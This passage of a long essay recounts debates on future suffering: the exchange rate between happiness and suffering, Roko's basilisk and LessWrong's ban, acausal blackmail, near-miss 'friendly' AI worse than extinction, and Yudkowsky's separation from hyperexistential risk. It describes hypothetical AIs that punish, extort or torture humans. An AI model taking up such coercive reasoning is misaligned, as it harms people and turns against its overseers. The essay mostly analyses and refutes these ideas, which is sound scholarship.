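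Tomasik's essay *Omelas and Space Colonization*, on his Reducing Suffering website, compares the future to Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He considers the comparison too favorable to space colonization, because he expects far more suffering per unit of happiness than in the story. A ratio of 50 would not reassure readers who would reject even Omelas.

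### Is there a common unit?

Tomasik did not accept the division used so far, in which the ratio of happiness to suffering is a matter of fact and the exchange rate between them is a matter of values. He wrote that happiness and suffering are not numbers "that live in the physics of the universe", and that when he gives a minute of sunshine +1 and a stubbed toe −3, he is only saying how much he cares about each. Stafforini, by contrast, thought that an experience could be twice as intense as another of the opposite kind regardless of what anyone cared about, and that the two kinds could cancel out like positive and negative electric charges.

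If Tomasik is right, *H* = *D* has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare the two. Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher who gives priority to reducing suffering, made this his main criticism of Shulman. He asked readers to imagine units of fear and pride, "fearons" and "pridons", and to say whether a joule produces more of one or the other. Nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each.

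One common proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice. Researchers might be able to do this for people with moderate pains, but it is much less clear how they would do it for a fish, let alone for hardware that doesn't exist yet. Knutsson added that a machine might go through a huge number of these differences without seeming to suffer severely.

He also noted that Shulman's equation compares totals. The best way to produce a large total might be to run many mild pleasures side by side, so *H* could equal *D* even if the most intense possible pain were far worse than the most intense possible pleasure was good. That difference in intensity would matter a great deal to people who give special weight to extreme suffering. And even if hedonium produced as much happiness per joule as dolorium produced suffering, one might take far fewer resources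 or be much easier to build than the other.

Shulman had suggested measuring pleasure and pain by people's choices and by the number of neurons involved. Knutsson asked how existing data on choices could support a claim about such hypothetical hardware. One could instead define equal amounts of pleasure and pain as amounts that a fully informed person would trade evenly. But that definition builds the exchange rate into the unit, so Ord and Tomasik would again disagree about which person to ask.

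Knutsson's criticism makes the equality harder to defend, but it doesn't support pessimism, because anyone who says that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure also needs a common unit for comparing the two.

### A box of pleasure and a box of pain

Shulman returned to the subject in 2017, in an exchange on LessWrong with the user cousin_it, who thought bad outcomes could be much worse than good ones could be good. As evidence, cousin_it said creating two universes, one full of pleasure and one full of pain, feels strongly negative overall. Shulman suspected that people who feel this way are comparing severe pains with weak pleasures. In their own lives, people accept pain for money, love or children, and mice will cross electrified surfaces to get tastier food.

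In reply, cousin_it specified a box of pleasure and a box of pain that take similar resources to make, and still strongly opposed creating the pair. Shulman agreed that with current technology, causing pain takes fewer resources than causing pleasure, but he thought evolution could explain this. Animals look for easy ways to get pleasure, and those that find one may neglect food and reproduction, so evolution has made such shortcuts harder to find or less rewarding. For example, we get bored with play, food is less pleasant when we are full, and populations with access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. Animals do not seek out pain, so there was less need to make it hard to produce.

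With full control over a nervous system, Shulman expected that engineers could create pleasures that people would trade about evenly, second for second, against the most intense pains. (In a December 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium, he had argued that even ordinary breeding could probably make farm animals less prone to suffering. Breeders had already changed turkeys so much that, on the same feed, birds from 2003 grew to 39 pounds and birds with 1966 genes to 21.)

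cousin_it then accepted that someone could build minds for which pleasure and pain took equal resources, but asked whether humans would sympathize with them enough to give them the universe. Shulman compared unfamiliar pleasures to music for someone born deaf, who should not dismiss it just because they have never heard it. He also mentioned people with pain asymbolia, who notice pain but do not mind it. Someone due to be cured of the condition tomorrow would still have good reason to object to being tortured the day after.

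The analogies are a convincing reply to anyone who ignores a pleasure because it is unfamiliar. Still cautious, cousin_it noted that music and chocolate are known to be mostly safe, while a series of changes to one's own mind might end with wanting nothing but paperclips. But this would also be a reason to doubt the importance of engineered pain, and hardly anyone would dismiss engineered agony. People who treat engineered pleasure and pain differently probably have a moral reason that no discovery about energy would change.

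### Later replies

Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, answered the evolutionary argument in a 2022 essay that is now in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). A suffering-focused Effective Altruism Forum user replied to the argument with an example that avoids extremes. Giving someone a headache for a day seems far worse than making them temporarily unconscious on their wedding day while they go on acting normally, even though the lost happiness might be more intense than the headache. If so, the judgment can't come from comparing the worst pains with weaker pleasures. The user granted that Shulman's argument was a reason for some suspicion of suffering-focused intuitions and some optimism about how much happiness there will be.

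Ord argued against negative utilitarianism in a 2013 essay, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* responds that strict symmetry between happiness and suffering appears to be the less common view among philosophers, and cites surveys that suggest the same about the public. This may well be true, but it doesn't justify an exchange rate of 1,000. Someone who counts suffering double also rejects strict symmetry, and would still think the future good on balance almost anywhere in Tomasik's range of 2 to 50.

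Tomasik had also told Shulman in 2012 that even if the future is good in expectation, improving it might be more cost-effective than making sure it happens. Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a similar case without relying on a high exchange rate. It separates the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century from the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and argues there is more room to improve the second. For example, suppose the probability is 80% and the expected value is 10% of the best achievable. Removing the risk entirely would multiply the future's expected value by 1.25, while raising the 10% to 20% would double it.

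## Roko's basilisk and the ban on discussing it, 2010 to 2015

In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko suggested that a Friendly AI might torture people who had known it was possible but had not done enough to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the argument, now known as Roko's basilisk. The ban lasted five years, although Tomasik and Shulman could argue freely on Felicifia about how much suffering the future might hold. The ban made the argument much more famous than the post had been.

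### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI in Roko's post was the one Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a Friendly AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If someone unknowingly reached for a glass of poisoned water, an AI acting on that person's extrapolated wishes would take the glass away. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out where people's extrapolated wishes agree and act on the wishes they share.

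With CEV, programmers would not need to write a complete and correct theory of ethics on the first try. CEV also seemed fairer than letting a few programmers choose the goals, and it left room for moral progress. But nobody could know beforehand what the AI would conclude, since programmers who knew the answer could give it to the AI directly. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, called CEV a candidate for the best way to give an AI good values, but said it might be very difficult to implement.

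Roko asked whether an AI built this way might punish people. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them would have a strong reason to want to exist sooner.

### Decisions that depend on predictions

The second part of the argument comes from decision theory, and the usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these:

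| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | You get $10, they get $10 | You get $0, they get $15 |
| You defect | You get $15, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

You get more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it will cause, so it recommends defecting, and two players who follow it get $1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so it seems better to cooperate.

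*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposed a theory for such cases that treats a decision as the result of a computation that may be running in more than one place. The theory recommends cooperating with a player who reasons the same way, as long as each knows this about the other. Wei Dai developed a related theory, updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best single action.

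The players do not have to be perfect copies. If the other player will make the same choice as you with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 10*q* dollars on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better if *q* is above 0.625. You need fairly good evidence about how the other player thinks, but you don't need to meet or even be alive at the same time.

Roko's post applied this to threats. Suppose Alice can read the program of Bob, a future machine, and sees that he will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum. If she is certain somebody will build Bob, she has a reason to pay him, although he doesn't exist yet. LessWrong users call this acausal blackmail, because the blackmailer does nothing that could cause the victim to pay. Stuart Armstrong had introduced the concept on the site in March 2010. Shulman had also been working on related problems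 at the Future of Humanity Institute and had discussed them with Roko, who shared lodgings with him in Oxford. Shulman later said Roko's post was based on garbled versions of that work.

### The post of July 23

Long extracts from the post survive in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong. On July 22, Roko had written about people who wanted to give everything they could to the Singularity Institute without neglecting those they loved. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. The next day's post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", proposed a solution.

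Roko also warned that a future Friendly AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all of their disposable income. The future might then be wonderful for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. People who had ignored the problem would be spared because the threat can influence only those who expect it. Giving more out of fear would not make things safer, since it would show that the threat was effective. Roko admitted that such punishment would be unjust, but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian".

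If the AI arrived within the donors' lifetimes, it could punish them directly. Otherwise it would have to simulate them, and the threat would work only on people who cared what happened to their copies. The AI would also need to reconstruct people accurately from whatever records remained, which may be impossible.

Roko argued that a person could meet the AI's demand, while spending only the price of a lottery ticket, by buying one and firmly committing to donate the winnings. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch.

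In the comments, a reader objected that threats of torture would turn people against the institute rather than make them donate. Roko agreed and sided with those people. He wanted to replace CEV with a design that could not threaten people trying to reduce existential risk.

### Why the threat fails

The most obvious objection was that the AI, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier, because punishment uses resources and cannot make the AI have existed any sooner. This objection is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory. But Roko had in mind an AI that might stick to a policy of punishment because people in the past had predicted that it would. Such an AI would decide based on whether the policy is worthwhile overall.

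Suppose that a person helps with probability *p*₀ if the AI has no policy of punishing, and with probability *p*₁ if it has one. Their help is worth *B* to the AI, and punishing someone who did not help costs it *c*. The policy is worthwhile only if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*B* > (1 − *p*₁)*c*.

The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is the expected cost of carrying out the threat. If a person ignores threats, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the left side is zero, so the AI can only lose by threatening them. If threats make a person hostile, the left side is negative. Yudkowsky gave the same advice in his first reply to Roko, telling people to make any trades with distant agents that benefit both sides and to ignore all blackmail.

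Even people who might give in are hard to blackmail this way. They have to guess what the AI will do without seeing its program, and the AI would do best if they expected punishment and it then didn't punish them. They would therefore need to know in detail how the AI reasons before they had good reason to expect it to follow through. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a victim even if they tried.

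Other objections concern the particular AI that Roko imagined. Hardly anyone wants a world run by torture, so it would be surprising if CEV led to one. Yudkowsky put the probability of a Friendly AI doing this at about zero, and said he would build a different AI if he expected it from some design. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people who did help. In 2020 Roko compared this to the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, which says there might equally be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

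In a November 2014 thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong users raised two gaps in the advice to ignore threats. One user pointed out that if the AI has to treat everyone alike, a few people who give in can make it worthwhile to punish the rest. If 1% of people would help because of the threat and the other 99% would never help, the policy is worthwhile when the AI gains more from one person's help than it loses by punishing 99 people. Another user asked what would happen if the blackmailer committed itself to punishing people whether or not this was worthwhile. Someone who ignored the threat would then suffer, although a blackmailer that expected people to ignore it would have no reason to make the commitment.

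Yudkowsky later described a more flexible policy, using a game in which two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, and would do better to ask for a fair half. In 2010 he had admitted that nobody could yet prove formally that ignoring blackmail was right. The question matters more for threats between AI systems, because two programs might be able to read each other's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk later studied such threats.

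### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied on July 24. He called Roko an idiot and told him, largely in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences a reason to carry out threats. He doubted, however, that anyone foolish enough to think about them knew the necessary details. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was already having terrible nightmares about the idea.

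According to RationalWiki, the post and its comments were deleted within four hours. In the notice that replaced them, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify the deletion even if everything in the discussion was false, "which is hopefully the case".

Roko deleted the rest of his posts and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He feared they had exposed him to great harm, with a probability of around 1 in 500.

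For years afterward, moderators removed comments on the subject. One user threatened to respond to every deletion by emailing right-wing bloggers, hoping to get a harmful regulation passed and so slightly raise existential risk. Yudkowsky had advised against giving in to blackmail, and he did not give in to this threat.

Late in 2010, Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky had meant well, and that reading the post would probably do most people more harm than good. But he thought the deletion was clearly a mistake because it had led more people to read the post, and he said Yudkowsky recognized this too. He also offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months. The bet made sense only if he thought the chance of another ban was below one in eleven.

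At first, people called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". The user cousin_it named it "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The name refers to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which certain images, called basilisks, kill anyone who looks at them.

Because LessWrong users could not discuss the argument on their own site, RationalWiki became the main source for it. In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article about the argument, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". That November the webcomic xkcd joked about it, and LessWrong users prepared for curious visitors. Several complained that a web search would lead visitors to RationalWiki and to nothing written by LessWrong. One suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another said that Yudkowsky had removed people from a LessWrong Facebook group after they took part in threads about the Slate article.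 Yudkowsky answered that he had been clearing out stupid comments in general, and that he considered mockery about the basilisk a legitimate target.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own account of the affair.

### What Yudkowsky believed

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in August 2014. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and elsewhere he called removing the post "a huge mistake". He denied ever thinking that an AI based on CEV would torture people. He said he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that could get its readers tortured had immediately posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky thought that some variant of the idea might work even though Roko's did not, and that reading about any of them would do nobody any good, so he saw no reason to leave the post up.

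The record from 2010 mostly supports Yudkowsky's account. In his first reply, he advised ignoring blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But in the same comment he wrote that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". In the deletion notice, he only hoped that the issues discussed were not real. He did not clearly distinguish Roko's version from possible variants at the time, so readers had some reason to conclude that he was worried about the post itself. He probably rejected the claim about Friendly AI but took the broader danger of acausal blackmail seriously.

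The ban was a poor response whether or not the idea was dangerous. If it was dangerous, an angry public reply in capital letters would draw attention to it. If it was harmless, the ban kept frightened people from reading the refutations, many of which were in the deleted comments. Bostrom, who has written about hazardous information, noted that the best response is often to proceed as though there were no hazard.

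### The common retelling

In the version most people have heard, members of the rationalist website LessWrong came to believe that a future AI would torture them unless they paid for its creation, and their leader, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the subject because he believed it too. A recent example is *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, which calls the basilisk a "belief" from Yudkowsky's website. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) more cautiously describes it as a meme for mocking LessWrong and notes that it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

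Any user with a few points could post on LessWrong, and most of those who replied to Roko rejected the argument. Gwern, a longtime member, said that only a few people there seemed to take it very seriously. But according to the RationalWiki article, Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. Auerbach claimed in Slate that at least some members believed everything the argument requires, but he gave no evidence beyond the ban. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought the idea was dangerous but did not think the basilisk would ever exist.

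The part about money is less accurate. RationalWiki's article introduces the basilisk as a reason to accept certain ideas about AI or to fund its development, but Roko concluded that the institute should change the AI's design. The confusion is understandable because he also discussed giving more out of fear and proposed the lottery ticket as a way to satisfy the AI. Neither the institute nor anyone else is known to have used the argument to raise money.

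In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler traced the influence of older religious arguments on Roko's and treated the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of "implicit religion". She noted the tension between this and the open atheism of the communities involved. Roko's argument resembles Pascal's wager, since both set a terrible punishment against a much smaller sacrifice in the present. However, Pascal's unbeliever risks hell even without having heard the wager, whereas Roko's AI had a reason to punish only people who knew about the argument. That difference is why Yudkowsky thought of deleting the post, and why some readers were upset at having read it.

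### Distress among readers

Some people were seriously frightened, including the person with nightmares and the readers mentioned in Yudkowsky's notice. RationalWiki's editors also received emails from distressed LessWrong readers who wanted help with an idea they could not discuss on LessWrong. Some of these readers already knew that the argument was bad but were anxious anyway. The editors wrote a section for distressed readers that refuted the argument and advised them to talk to people outside the community or to a therapist.

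Later accounts exaggerated this. The Observer reported a rumor that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and Wikipedia for a time attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that several readers had. Both stories may have come from Roko's remark about nightmares.

The best numbers come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, which asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk:

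| Answer | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never felt any | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| Felt some, but put it down to being a worrier in general | 189 | 11.8% |
| Felt some, without that qualification | 142 | 8.8% |

About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety at some point, but more than half of them attributed it to their general tendency to worry. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the question covered everything from a moment's unease to lasting fear, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people suffered badly.

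In 2025 The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. The newspaper quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture LaSota until the end of the universe for trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a Friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough. Someone who feared both would have no safe choice, which is the "many gods" objection again. The quotation is evidence of LaSota's fear, but not that the basilisk caused anything the group did.

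### The effect on later discussion

The basilisk introduced many people to the idea that advanced AI might lead to outcomes worse than death, but it prompted little research on them. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong user, recalled in June 2017 that people had either never mentioned the affair again or repeatedly complained about how Yudkowsky had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that such outcomes deserved study as a separate category.

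Another user in the same discussion remembered things differently, and cited the scandal as evidence that risks of astronomical suffering had been familiar on LessWrong all along. Wei Dai also pointed to some discussion of such risks in 2012 and occasionally since then. The ban covered only the basilisk, so people could still write about wild animals in space or suffering subroutines. But it probably made the worst outcomes of AI more embarrassing to discuss. Anyone who raised them could expect to hear about the basilisk, and people who wanted academics to take AI safety seriously had a reason to avoid that.

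Sotala's recollection is right about research, but a few users drew a broader conclusion soon after the deletion. In a thread from late 2010, one of them reasoned that nobody yet had the power to torture anyone forever, but the Singularity Institute planned to build something that would. If its values came from the wishes of all humanity, and humanity hated you, it might use that power on you. The user added that a paperclip maximizer might kill you but would have no motive to torture you. Somebody replied that a person acting as a "last judge" could preview the AI's plans and, if they involved torture, have the programmers fix the error and try again. Another user was not reassured by the institute's promises, and would rather see the universe turned into paperclips than support a project with any chance of leading to endless torture.

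## The argument that an almost friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one

Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Singularity Institute who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, also thought some outcomes would be worse than a universe of paperclips, and he used this to argue against the institute's whole project. He argued that an AI indifferent to people would probably kill them. If programmers made a mistake while trying to make an AI friendly, its goals would still involve people, and it might keep them alive in conditions nobody would choose. Writers later called such an AI a near miss, because its goals are close to human values but differ in a way that produces terrible outcomes.

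### Kruel and the 2012 draft

Kruel expected a failed attempt at Friendly AI to be more likely than an ordinary AI to use blackmail, keep humans alive and go wrong in horrible ways. He thought a simple machine that turned the universe into lifeless matter would usually do far less harm. He illustrated this with graphs, and another user asked where he got the figures.

Wei Dai answered that it was too early to decide. Dai thought that if a lifeless universe turned out to be the best option, the right group to bring it about would resemble the Singularity Institute but be less attached to Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said he wanted to do whatever was best and was not committed to Friendly AI. Kruel asked how he could know that the institute would not launch "a half-baked friendly AI that will turn the world into a hell", and whether he could trust a few people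 with that much power. Muehlhauser replied "Hell no" and said it was an open problem how to be sure of a team's altruism.

In 2012 a game developer who posted as Dmytry made the argument at more length in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, where FAI stands for Friendly AI. One of his examples is an AI that loves mankind but concludes, through a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to follow, that it should put humanity down like an old, sick dog, so it makes a virus that keeps people intensely happy until they die. In another example, an AI cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different wishes of the two hemispheres. Dmytry found it hard to think of any flaw in an AI's friendliness that would not be horrifying.

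He also argued that indifferent AIs might be less dangerous than LessWrong users assumed. Evolution is indifferent, yet it produced humans, who sign treaties against whaling and protect endangered species at some sacrifice. An AI might spare humanity for similar reasons. A reader objected that nearly all AIs would need resources and that humans are a nearby source, so even a slight convenience would be reason enough to kill them. Another pointed out that humans are a poor sample of possible minds, since our goals are bound to resemble our own. These replies seem right to me, but they don't address the other half of his argument, that an almost friendly AI could be worse than one that kills everyone.

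Dmytry did not expect programmers to aim precisely enough to avoid the near misses. He compared the designs around a Friendly AI to a minefield, and testing them to using a mine detector that works by hitting the ground. He added that distances behave strangely when there are many ways to go wrong. If a design has two settings, each off by a random amount of up to one unit in either direction, it will be within one unit of the ideal nearly four times in five. With ten such settings, that happens only about once in 400 tries. This is a reason to expect programmers to miss, but it doesn't show that the designs around a Friendly AI are dangerous.

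A comment under the draft reduced the argument to three steps:

1. As AI designs approach a Friendly AI, they can become much worse for humanity than random AIs that just kill everyone.
2. People make so many kinds of mistakes that they will almost certainly end up with a bad random AI or a monstrous near miss, even when they believe their design is good.
3. It is therefore not obvious that working toward Friendly AI helps humanity.

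The commenter was very probably cousin_it, whom Dai asked in 2017, "Didn't you realize this yourself back in 2012?" The second step originally mentioned only the monstrous near miss. Somebody objected that people were too unreliable to get that close and were far more likely to build an AI that just killed everyone. The present wording allows for both outcomes. Another user admitted that a form of this argument had kept them from helping the institute.

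### The cluster around Friendly AI

One LessWrong user cited the chance of waking up in a "personal hell-world" as a reason not to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Someone then asked whether Dai knew a better argument than Kruel's for thinking that a failed attempt at Friendly AI could be worse than extinction.

The reply, probably Dai's own, compared any AI project to a shot at a target in the space of possible designs. A project that aims at Friendly AI could miss and land on a nearby design, and the designs that lead to outcomes worse than extinction cluster around Friendly AI. Such a project may therefore be more likely to produce one of them than a project that ignores friendliness and aims elsewhere.

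A reader wanted somebody like Dai to develop the claim about clustering. Dai thought it was obvious and had little to add, except that an AI that extracted its values automatically from human minds seemed more dangerous to him than one whose programmers wrote the values in by hand. Another user did not find the clustering claim obvious at all.

A third user tried to list the ways an AI could narrowly miss being friendly. It might lack an essential value, have a false one, or combine the right values incorrectly. It might also have the right values but misapply them. For example, it could mistake unconscious programs for people and fill space with a utopia that nobody experiences, or make real people endure hardship for the sake of those programs. The user noted that neither example was worse than extinction, since the empty utopia is extinction and the other outcome is only a life of privation.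 This is a problem for anyone who thinks it obvious that outcomes worse than extinction cluster around friendly AI.

Muehlhauser considered the question open. In October 2013 he discussed the institute's plans with Yudkowsky and several outsiders, and the meeting was transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He wanted to learn, among other things, how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around Friendly AIs, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. He expected to find out by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair". This was one of his reasons for moving the institute toward technical research. The reason is slightly awkward, because the work needed to locate the bad designs would also bring people closer to them.

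### Fragile values

The draft's readers and later writers connected the argument with Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. In his best-known example, which concerns boredom, an AI has nearly all human values but lacks the wish to avoid repetition. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might know which feelings people most enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something, and so fill the universe with minds that feel they have made a great discovery when they have not.

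In these examples, an AI that gets nine values out of ten right produces a future far less than nine tenths as good. Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose omission could destroy all the value of the future, but he did not claim this of every value.

But the essay is about futures with no value, and the near-miss argument depends on futures that are much worse than nothing. Endlessly repeating one happy experience would waste the universe, but few people would prefer extinction to it. The error would produce a terrible future only if it left many conscious minds in existence and made their lives bad.

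During a debate about s-risks in June 2017, cousin_it wrote a comment that drew many replies, describing the possible outcomes as a landscape. Most superintelligent AIs lie on a big flat plain, where everyone simply dies. Friendly AI is a tall, sharp peak, surrounded by a pit that is much deeper than the peak is high. The pit contains many of the designs that would sound natural to humans. cousin_it concluded that the pit needs to be compared with the peak, and "if the pit is more likely, I'd rather have the plain."

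An example with invented numbers makes the comparison clearer. Let a friendly future be worth +100 and an empty one 0. One project ignores friendliness, and the other aims at it:

| Project (invented numbers) | Friendly | Empty | Near miss | Expected value if a near miss is worth −100 | Expected value if it is worth −1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores friendliness | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | −0.1 | −1 |
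| Aims at friendliness | 10% | 85% | 5% | +5 | −40 |

Aiming at friendliness adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a friendly future and 4.9 points to the chance of a near miss. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if a near miss is no worse than about −204, roughly twice as bad as the friendly future is good. If a near miss would contain as many miserable minds as the friendly future would contain happy ones, and they would feel as strongly, a classical utilitarian should favor the attempt. Someone who weighs suffering three times as heavily as equally intense happiness should oppose it.

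The result also depends on how well the project can distinguish a near miss from success. If better safety work cut the chance of a near miss from 5% to 0.5%, and the other 4.5% became empty futures instead, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as a near miss was less than 25 times as bad as success was good.

cousin_it's preference for the plain relies on the pit being far deeper than the peak is high. With a pit that deep, the plain can be the better choice even when the pit is less likely than the peak, as in the last column of the table. With a shallow pit, the attempt could be worthwhile even if it failed into the pit more often than it succeeded.

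### How near, and in which direction?

People who doubted the argument often said that nobody would get close enough to a Friendly AI for near misses to matter. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if the extra chances of success and of a near miss both shrink tenfold, the break-even point in the example stays at 204. The attempt matters less, but if it was a bad idea before, it still is. The objection is stronger if the pit is much narrower than the circle of uncertainty. A clumsy project would then usually miss both the pit and the peak, and most of the danger would come from projects that were nearly good enough.

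One of Kruel's readers doubted that near misses were so bad, and mentioned "Failed Utopia #4-2", a story Yudkowsky published in January 2009. In it, an AI has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus and made a new, more compatible partner for each of them. They are young and healthy, but many are desperate to have their families back. The reader thought this sounded much better than a bunch of paperclips, and that "orgasmium", much the same thing as hedonium, was at least as good.

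Both examples are near misses by Yudkowsky's standards, and anyone who would rather be alive on Mars than dead should agree that they are better than extinction. Much of Dmytry's own list is similar. His bliss virus kills everyone happily, which is hardly worse than killing them without the happiness. Someone who thinks a near miss must be hellish probably confuses futures that humans would reject with futures in which somebody suffers terribly, since both can be called "horrifying".

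A mistake about a value doesn't usually reverse it. An AI whose goals leave out pain, such as a paperclip maximizer, doesn't set out to hurt people. The danger comes when the AI's goals leave out pain but include some other human value that requires people to exist. For example, an AI that wanted only to keep as many people alive for as long as possible would never let anyone die, and it would not keep them comfortable if the resources could keep more of them alive. I think this is the most convincing kind of near miss, because it doesn't require anyone to reverse a value, and a well-meaning person might write down such a goal.

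No one knows yet how many mistakes are of this kind. The argument shows that trying to make an AI friendly makes some terrible outcomes more likely, since an AI has to represent people in its goals before it can get them wrong in this way. But these outcomes may still be too unlikely to outweigh the chance of success.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

By December 2017 Yudkowsky, the founder of Friendly AI research, had turned the worry into a design principle. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he proposed that an advanced AI's design should be far away in the space of possible designs from any AI that would produce a fate worse than death.

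Suppose that programmers could write down humanity's true values as a function *V* that scores every possible future. An AI that maximized *V* would seek the best of these futures, but changing one sign in its program would make it maximize −*V* and seek the worst future that physics allows. A cosmic ray that flipped a single bit in a poorly designed computer could make that change. Extortion is another danger, because anyone who could read the AI's goals could work out which future it ranks lowest and threaten to bring it about.

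Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy. The AI would maximize *V* + *W*, where *W* treats one harmless event, somebody writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst thing imaginable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* runs from −100 to +100, and *W* is 0 if nobody writes the string and −1,000,000 if the universe is full of it. A working AI avoids the string and pursues *V*. If the sign of its goal flips, it can gain at most 100 points by tormenting people but a million by covering the universe in paper with the string on it, so it makes the paper, which is no worse than making paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to write the string rather than to torment people.

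He then explained why this would fail. A clever AI would notice that nobody would ever want to fill the universe with that string if its own goals did not single it out. The surest way to prevent the disaster would be to build a successor without *W*, and the decoy would be gone. To fix this, the programmers could choose an event that they didn't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. They would also have to give *W* the right weight, or the AI would spend all its effort on preventing a meaningless event and neglect *V*. (Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk later worked on a similar idea for deflecting threats, under the name "surrogate goals".)

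Yudkowsky preferred that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks and have only those effects on the world that its operators had approved. He wanted it to lack a full account of human values, and especially any information about what is worse than death. Flipping the sign of such an AI's goals might make it kill everyone, but would not make it aim for a universe of torture. If the AI learned from labeled examples, he wanted people to give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

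Yudkowsky thus accepted the central claim of the 2012 argument, that some of the worst designs lie next to the best one. But he concluded that people should begin with an AI far from the best design, not that they should stop working on friendly AI. By this standard, an AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal of 2004, would be dangerous to build first, because it would have to learn everything that people value.

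He also thought that few AI designs would lead to outcomes worse than death. He believed that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is likewise close to one that gets −34, and engineers try to prevent the error. But most simple goals lead to a universe where people are merely dead. An AI has to pick out very particular futures to produce a hell, so designers can stay well clear of those futures, and the stakes justify removing even tiny probabilities of hell.

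Readers of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the same text on another site, found two difficulties. The first is that an AI that puts death and fates worse than death in one category will treat them as equally bad. If it has to choose between extinction and a hell, it may choose the hell, and it would refuse to help a severely ill person who begged to die. The second is that values are comparisons. To learn how much people value being free of pain, an AI has to compare that state with pain, so it is hard to see how it could learn what people want without also learning what they dread.

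The second difficulty has become more pressing since 2017. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which describes in detail what people find unbearable. Nobody could keep this knowledge out of such a model without making it much less useful. Yudkowsky's principle can still apply to the model's goals, but that offers weaker protection than keeping the knowledge out of the model would.

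### Tomasik on slightly misaligned AI

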